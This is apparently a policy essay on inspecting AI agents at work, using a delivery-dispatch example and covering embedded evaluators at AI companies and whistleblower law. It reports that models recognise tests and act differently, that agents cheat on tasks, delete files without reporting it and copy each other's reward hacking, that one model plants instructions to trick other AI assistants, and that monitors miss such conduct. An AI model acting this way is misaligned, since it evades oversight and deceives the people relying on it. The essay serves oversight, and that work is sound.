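An official should ask for these notes and read them as she would a manager's memo, which shows what somebody wrote at the time and may be self-serving. The firm may have only a summary, since model makers often don't give customers the full text.

AISI's experiment was a kind of replay test, and a union could ask the delivery firm to run a similar one that changes how far a rider is from her bonus. The experiment covered only hacking exercises, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so it doesn't show how often a dispatch agent would ignore its instructions.

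### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous version, already listed such findings among the limits of its safety tests. In another set of AISI tests, Mythos 5's notes mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and also misbehaved less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from recognising the test.

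OpenAI warns that, as training continues, a model's reasoning about how its maker grades or oversees it may no longer be visible in what it writes.

An agent could therefore behave differently when a union inspects it than it does in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's emissions software did in tests, even if nobody at the firm planned it. The agent would easily recognise an invented case, with a rider called Test Rider 1 and an order for 100 pizzas, as a test. A real Friday evening from the log should be harder to tell from ordinary work, which is another reason to replay real cases.

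### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Misconduct rates vary so much between models that a result for one is weak evidence about another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A dispatch agent under pressure to improve punctuality might similarly recommend that the firm suspend its slowest riders.

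These rates probably don't apply to dispatch, but if they did, an official would need to see about three runs of the worst model, or about 370 of the best, to have a 95% chance of catching it cheating.

Worker representatives need to know which model and version is in use, not only who made it. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Versions can differ even more. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for the later GPT-6 Astra, though the second figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its notes that the results it was getting were fake. A delivery firm that upgrades its AI dispatcher could therefore get a much better or much worse one.

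The scores are also less exact than they look. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

A low score is of limited help with rare faults. Suppose the agent wrongly penalises a rider in one decision out of 10,000. A test of 300 decisions would have a 97% chance of finding nothing, and by the rule of three, a clean result would only put the error rate below about 1%. If the agent made 50,000 decisions a day, it would make the mistake about five times a day. The official would need 30,000 clean decisions to bring the limit down to one in 10,000, which is far too many to read. But the firm's log would contain that many decisions in less than a day, and riders who think the agent penalised them can tell her where to start.

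Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

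If the delivery firm ran one agent per district and let the agents share notes, misconduct could be common in five neighbouring districts and absent from the other 15. Even a large sample of records from one district would be a poor guide to the whole city. The official would learn more by taking a few records from every district and asking whether the agents can read each other's notes.

### An AI model to read the log

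AI models also let officials who can't program do inspection work that previously required an engineer. An official can now give a model a month of job offers and ask, in plain English, for every suspension that a reviewer approved within ten seconds of the previous one. The model writes a short program that produces the list, and she can open a few of the records to check that they are what she asked for. If the firm hands over its code, she can also have a model look for each place where the number of deliveries completed today affects an offer.

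Public bodies have started to release tools for this kind of work. AISI's Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did, decide what to look at closely and check their interpretation against the record. It is open-source, but AISI designed it for people who test AI models, so a union would probably need some help to set it up.

AI systems that review records sometimes miss things. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The first search, by AI agents, covered about 141,000 records and led to three incidents, but it overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the gap only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records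 for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude did not review the other 98% of the records, so the result depends heavily on the first scan.

NIST, the American standards agency, used an AI tool to look for cheating in its records of earlier tests. People checked every case of successful cheating that the tool reported, but the agency warns that it may have missed others. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of records from one set of hacking exercises, whereas the Dreadnode study, which checked every record individually, found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. The two studies used different models and counted different things, so comparing them can't show how much NIST's tool missed.

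False alarms are a bigger nuisance when the fault is rare. Suppose 200 of the firm's 20,000 suspensions had no real human review. An AI reader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. (These rates are invented.) It then flags

$$0.9 \times 200 + 0.02 \times 19{,}800 = 576$$

suspensions, of which only 180, or 31%, are genuine faults. The official still has to read all 576, and 20 faults escape her. This is nevertheless a huge improvement on reading 20,000, and it could turn a month of work into a few days.

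She needs no technical skill to estimate how much the tool misses. Before she starts, she collects 20 cases that riders have already documented and checks that they are in the log. If the tool finds only 12 of them, it is probably missing many others, and she should rephrase the question or read more of the log herself.

An AI reader may also accept the agent's own account too readily. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its automated monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour in an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The official could reduce this risk by having the tool list what the agent did before showing it the agent's reasons.

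Mythos 5 also tried to trick other AI coding assistants by planting instructions in text they would read. A dishonest firm, or conceivably the agent itself, could do the same to the AI that a union uses to read a log, by hiding an instruction in the log to report no problems. Having two models from different companies read the same log would help, though the same instruction might fool both.

The log also contains the names and movements of hundreds of riders. Before the official uploads it to an AI company's website, she needs to know whether privacy law allows this, and a firm that wants to refuse her the log will certainly raise the question. She can avoid the problem by using a model that runs on the union's own computer or one that the firm provides in a room on its premises, though with the firm's model she would again be relying on the firm's software to inspect the firm.

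## How should access be designed for more capable AI?

A union official in New South Wales will have a legal right to assistance in inspecting an AI dispatcher, but she lacks the skill to examine the model inside it. A few outside researchers now working at the companies that make such models have that skill and can see far more than she can, but they are there only because the companies agreed to it.

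Embedded evaluators are researchers who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that they can observe a model during training and talk directly to employees, but that nobody has yet set standards for what they should see or how they should report it.

### The choices in any set of rules

Rules for inspecting an AI system need to set out who may inspect it, what must happen before an inspection, how much notice the company gets, and how much of the system the inspector may examine. They also need to cover whose expert helps, what stays secret, who settles disputes, what happens if the company refuses, and what the inspector may publish.

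Two AI companies have recently made these choices for themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

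| Choice | Union entry in New South Wales | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | An official with an entry permit | Six METR staff | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What has to happen first | The official reasonably suspects a breach of safety law | Anthropic agrees | OpenAI agrees |
| Notice | 48 hours to 14 days | Evaluators are already on site | Six weeks on site, from early December 2026 |
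| Depth | Whatever is relevant to the suspected breach | Close to what an employee sees | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of past runs |
| Whose expert | Probably the firm's | The evaluators are experts | The evaluators are experts |
| Secrecy | The firm can withhold what another law forbids it to show | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions |
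| Who settles disputes | The Industrial Relations Commission | Anthropic in the end, since access is voluntary | OpenAI executives, then a committee of its foundation's board |
| If the company refuses | A fine of up to about A$78,000 | No fine | No fine, but Transluce can report the refusal |
| Publication | Nothing unrelated to the suspected breach | METR's findings, with no veto for Anthropic | Findings on released models only |

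The union official is the only one of the three whom the company can't lawfully turn away, but she is also the only one who needs a suspicion before she starts. That requirement will matter more as AI improves. A rider can feel that an app has begun to rush her, but she is unlikely to notice an agent that makes one bad decision in 10,000. British mining law let workers' inspectors visit once a month whether or not they suspected anything, and similar routine visits would suit AI agents better than inspections allowed only after a complaint.

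Three members of the US Congress want the law to put evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes their draft SAFE AI Act, which would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the evaluators would work for the government. A company could therefore neither choose nor dismiss them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around mid-2028. The sponsors' announcement describes no role for workers or unions in the inspections.

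### Access on the company's terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues the scheme falls short of the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

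The assessors did obtain the right to report what they were and weren't allowed to see, and unions should seek the same right. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for the six people it is sending to OpenAI for four months. Publishing this information doesn't reveal the company's secrets, and it stops readers from assuming that assessors who found nothing had looked everywhere. A union official could keep a similar list while inspecting a dispatch system. Her members and the regulator ought to know if the firm showed her the map but refused to show her the settings history.

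Apollo also accepted a condition that looks worse. It can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer admits that a monitor misses half of what it should catch, Apollo may never be able to publish that, although it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Formal confirmation would be more useful to a union official, provided that the firm had to give it and it did not limit what she could do. If a manager had to sign a statement that the dispatch system ignores bonuses, he would have a reason to check with an engineer first, and she would have a claim that an expert or a later log could prove false. Without the statement, she would have only his word. Britain's 1919 checkweighing Act relied on signed statements in much the same way.

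### What the unedited version showed METR

METR reviewed Anthropic under different terms in October and November 2026, and the results suggest how much access matters. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The public version omitted some material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version and assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

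Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues carried out their review under an earlier agreement, without employee-like access. They called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Reading the unedited version of that one document was enough to change their view of the monitoring. Anyone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

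Worker representatives could face the same problem when a platform sends them an edited safety evaluation of its dispatcher. A right to see the internal version, or to have an expert read it and say whether the missing parts affect its conclusions, would be a simple addition to the disclosure laws. It would not require an engineer, a replay or access to the software.

Anthropic gave METR deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, sharing a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but this time thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

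Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

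A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, and on 4 December Anthropic declined to give it the full version. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

A company will show more to people who can't repeat what they see, but someone with public authority should be able to see all the evidence. At OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but is not an outside regulator. The rule in EU data protection law is better, because disputed trade secrets go to an authority or a court.

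### Leaving it to the experts

One possible design is to let only experts inspect AI systems, since no union official could assess a training run. This argument gets stronger as models get more capable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

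But experts at the model's maker would see little of what matters to a rider. Suppose the imaginary delivery firm builds its dispatch agent on a model that METR has examined thoroughly. METR might know that the model tends to cheat when a target is hard to meet, which would be worth telling the union. It would not know that the firm had given the agent a punctuality target that riders can meet only by running red lights, because the target is in the firm's instructions, which the model's maker may never read.

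Experts could inspect the delivery firm too, but inspecting every firm would take many experts. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks. If one expert needed three weeks to examine a workplace system, each expert could examine about 15 firms a year, and it would take about 67 experts to visit 1,000 firms once a year. Annual visits would still be too rare to catch an offset that changed on 14 March and changed back in June.

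Independence is another difficulty. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who sit permanently in banks, but bank examiners work for the state and banks can't make them leave.

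Gyges goes a little too far. METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have enjoyed, including that the risk report was far from adequate. Such findings are a check on a company even if they can only embarrass it, but that check depends on the company continuing to tolerate embarrassment and on METR continuing to risk its access.

Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies could make the problem worse. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns part of its income by helping businesses adopt AI. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from the cost of computing and a place to work.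 British miners paid their own checkweighman, so he did not depend on the mine owner for his wages.

### Giving worker representatives everything

A legislature could instead give worker representatives deep access, so that the official could examine the delivery firm's code, logs, settings and instructions whenever she liked. She would no longer depend on a manager to choose which screens she saw. With an AI model to search the logs, she could also do a good deal of work that used to require an engineer, and she should be able to do more as the models improve.

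A law could give the worker representative the agent's instructions, its settings history and a complete log without involving the model's maker. These would help her much more than access to the model's weights, which the delivery firm doesn't hold. The weights would add almost nothing, because she couldn't work out from several billion numbers why a rider lost an order.

Even then, she may find a pattern she can't explain. Suppose the log shows that riders close to a bonus get 10% fewer offers than riders in the same district at the same hour. The firm replies that these riders are tired and respond more slowly. She negotiates pay with the firm, so the Commission may give her interpretation no more weight than the firm's. To settle the question, she needs a replay and someone whose account of it both sides would accept.

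Employers could also use deep access against workers. In New Zealand, a mine manager used books signed by the workers' inspectors to show that they had been satisfied with the ventilation. A delivery firm could tell a court that the union had every log for a year and raised no objection. The more a union representative could have seen, the better this defence sounds, even if she understood very little of the material. A law that grants deep access should therefore provide that an inspection doesn't count as approval.

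### Representatives first, then experts, then the state

A third design divides the work. Representatives notice that something is wrong and start the inspection, experts test what the representatives can't, and the state makes the firm change. No law seems to combine the steps in quite this way, though most of them already exist somewhere. At the delivery firm, they might work like this:

1. Riders report that the app has begun to allow 19 minutes for a trip that used to get 22. The union gives notice, and from that moment the firm must preserve its logs and settings.
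2. The official inspects the instructions, the settings history and any log entries she chooses. If she finds the changed offset and the firm agrees to reverse it, the matter ends there.
3. If the firm disputes what she has found, she calls in an expert from a public list. The expert replays past evenings and tells both sides the result, but keeps the firm's secrets.
4. The expert's full findings go to a state inspector, who has to respond by a deadline and can order the firm to change the system.

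The expert needs a question that the evidence could answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. The proposal concerns AI models that secretly subvert their developers, but the method would suit a workplace just as well. For example, "the dispatcher is fair" is too vague to test, but a few hundred replays could disprove the claim that "the agent ignores how close a rider is to a bonus."

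Some faults will be in the model rather than in anything the delivery firm wrote. The expert could then ask the evaluators who work at the model's maker whether, for example, the model has ignored similar instructions in other tests. No rule obliges evaluators to take outside questions, and their agreements with the companies may prevent them from answering. But METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines at OpenAI, so it could presumably include a few tests based on workplace complaints. Riders would then benefit somewhat, if indirectly, from the deepest access that anyone outside the companies has.

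The main weakness of a layered scheme is that every layer can fail. Suppose riders notice 60% of serious faults, experts confirm 80% of those, and the state acts on half of what the experts confirm. (These figures are invented.) The scheme then corrects

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 24\%$$

of serious faults, although each layer did at least half of its job. If the union could take a confirmed fault to the Commission whenever the state missed its deadline, and won half of those cases, the share would rise to 36%. This is a good argument for the ACTU's proposal to let unions hold employers to account when a regulator is unable or unwilling to prosecute.

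Improving the first layer is harder, because workers can't notice everything. Foodinho's riders couldn't tell that the app was sending their locations to other companies after work. Job applicants rejected by an AI system rarely meet to compare their experiences. Experts and state inspectors therefore also need to inspect some firms at random, without waiting for a complaint.

The layered design looks the most promising of the three, mainly because experts alone don't know where to look and representatives alone can't prove what they find. But this judgement is based on the record of older schemes, such as the one in Queensland's mines, and nobody has yet tried the whole sequence on software.

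### Stolen weights and dangerous knowledge

AI companies' most serious objection to outside inspectors is that an inspector might leak the model. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Leaked details of how a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons could be dangerous even without the weights.

Neither risk is very relevant when a union official at a delivery firm needs a log of job offers. Employers may still cite these risks to refuse access, because they sound more serious than a wish to keep a pay formula private. A good rule would require a firm to name the specific item that is dangerous and show the official the rest.

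The objection is stronger at the companies that make the models. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it protects. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

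Companies can also reduce the risk of leaks by having inspectors work on company equipment. METR's staff do this at Anthropic, and OpenAI provides the devices for Transluce. A union's expert could likewise study a dispatcher's logs in a room at the delivery firm without taking a copy away. The firm could then watch what the expert searches for, so the law should forbid such monitoring except to investigate a leak.

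### Too few experts

Most workplace inspections don't need someone who can evaluate an advanced model. An ordinary data analyst could replay a dispatching system's decisions, and a union official can read a settings page. A scheme that required an expert evaluator at every warehouse would fail, because few people can do that work and both AI companies and governments want to hire them.

Funding is also growing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. None of this money is for workplaces, but some of the tools and trained people may end up there. A few experts can cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month.

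Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would especially help unions, because once an expert has written a replay test for the bonus complaint, another analyst could adapt it for the next delivery firm in much less time.

### Inspectors with an agenda

Employers fear that unions would use inspections to win pay disputes. Union representatives in Queensland's mines have shown restraint, but this is only partly reassuring.

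The layered scheme limits the damage because the expert sees the most sensitive material and reports only the answer. For example, the union learns whether bonus progress affects offers, and perhaps by how much, but not how the firm sets its prices. A firm that thinks a complaint is a pretext could ask the Commission to narrow the question before the expert begins.

Experts can also have an agenda. A consultancy that hopes for more work from a company has a reason to soften its criticism, so its interests should be a concern as well as the union's. Both problems would be smaller if the union chose the expert from a list that the state maintains, and the expert were paid from a levy on all firms that use such systems.

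### The café with a rota app

A café with eight staff may rent an app that writes its rota. The owner doesn't know how the app works and can't afford an engineer to rerun its decisions from last Friday. She can fairly object if the law gives her the same duties as a platform with 5,000 riders.

Inspecting a shift-scheduling app once, at the company that makes it, would take less time than inspecting it at every workplace that uses it. Suppose 400 cafés use the same app and a full examination takes an engineer three days. Examining it separately at every café would take 1,200 days. One examination at the supplier, plus half an hour at each café to check its settings, would take about 28 working days in total. The café visits are still necessary because a manager may have set the minimum rest between shifts to seven hours when the supplier recommends eleven.

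However, a café has little power to make a software company answer questions, so the supplier would have to owe the duty directly, unlike in New South Wales. Small firms could also meet most of a record-keeping duty by choosing an app that stores its settings history automatically. If the law required workplace software to keep this history before it could be sold, the café would have to do almost nothing.

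### Should AI companies' own staff have a right to inspect?

The engineers who build a new AI model are usually the people best placed to notice its faults. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of them if they speak up. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, compares it with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Several groups are watching how California applies the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect how AI is governed elsewhere.

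SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who disclose a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

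SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports also appears to leave out embedded evaluators, who are neither public officials nor employees. An engineer who reported concerns to embedded METR staff might therefore have less protection under SB 53 than if she had written to the attorney general.

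SB 53 gives staff a right to report what they know, but no right to find out more. A checkweighman with the same rights could have complained about the scale but not tested it. An engineer who suspects that a monitor has stopped working can report her suspicion, but the Act doesn't entitle her to see the monitor's records if the company keeps them from her team.

A stronger law could let staff elect a safety representative with a right to see those records, reports of past incidents and the internal version of any risk assessment. The representative would understand them without an expert's help and would still be there after a six-week pilot ended. Employees could talk to her in confidence, and she could alert the embedded evaluators to anything they had missed.

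There are two good arguments against relying on a worker representative alone to inspect an AI model, and for having outside evaluators as well. Miners who inspected for gas were protecting their own lives, whereas the people an AI model harms will mostly be strangers to the staff who built it. Those staff may also own shares in the company, so they could lose money if a representative's findings delay a release.

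The representative's job would also need protection. A pit owner could sack an early checkweighman, but an AI company could act less visibly, by removing a representative's access to a project or leaving her out of the meetings where engineers discuss it. The law would have to treat either as retaliation and let her take the evidence to a regulator without first asking the company's permission.
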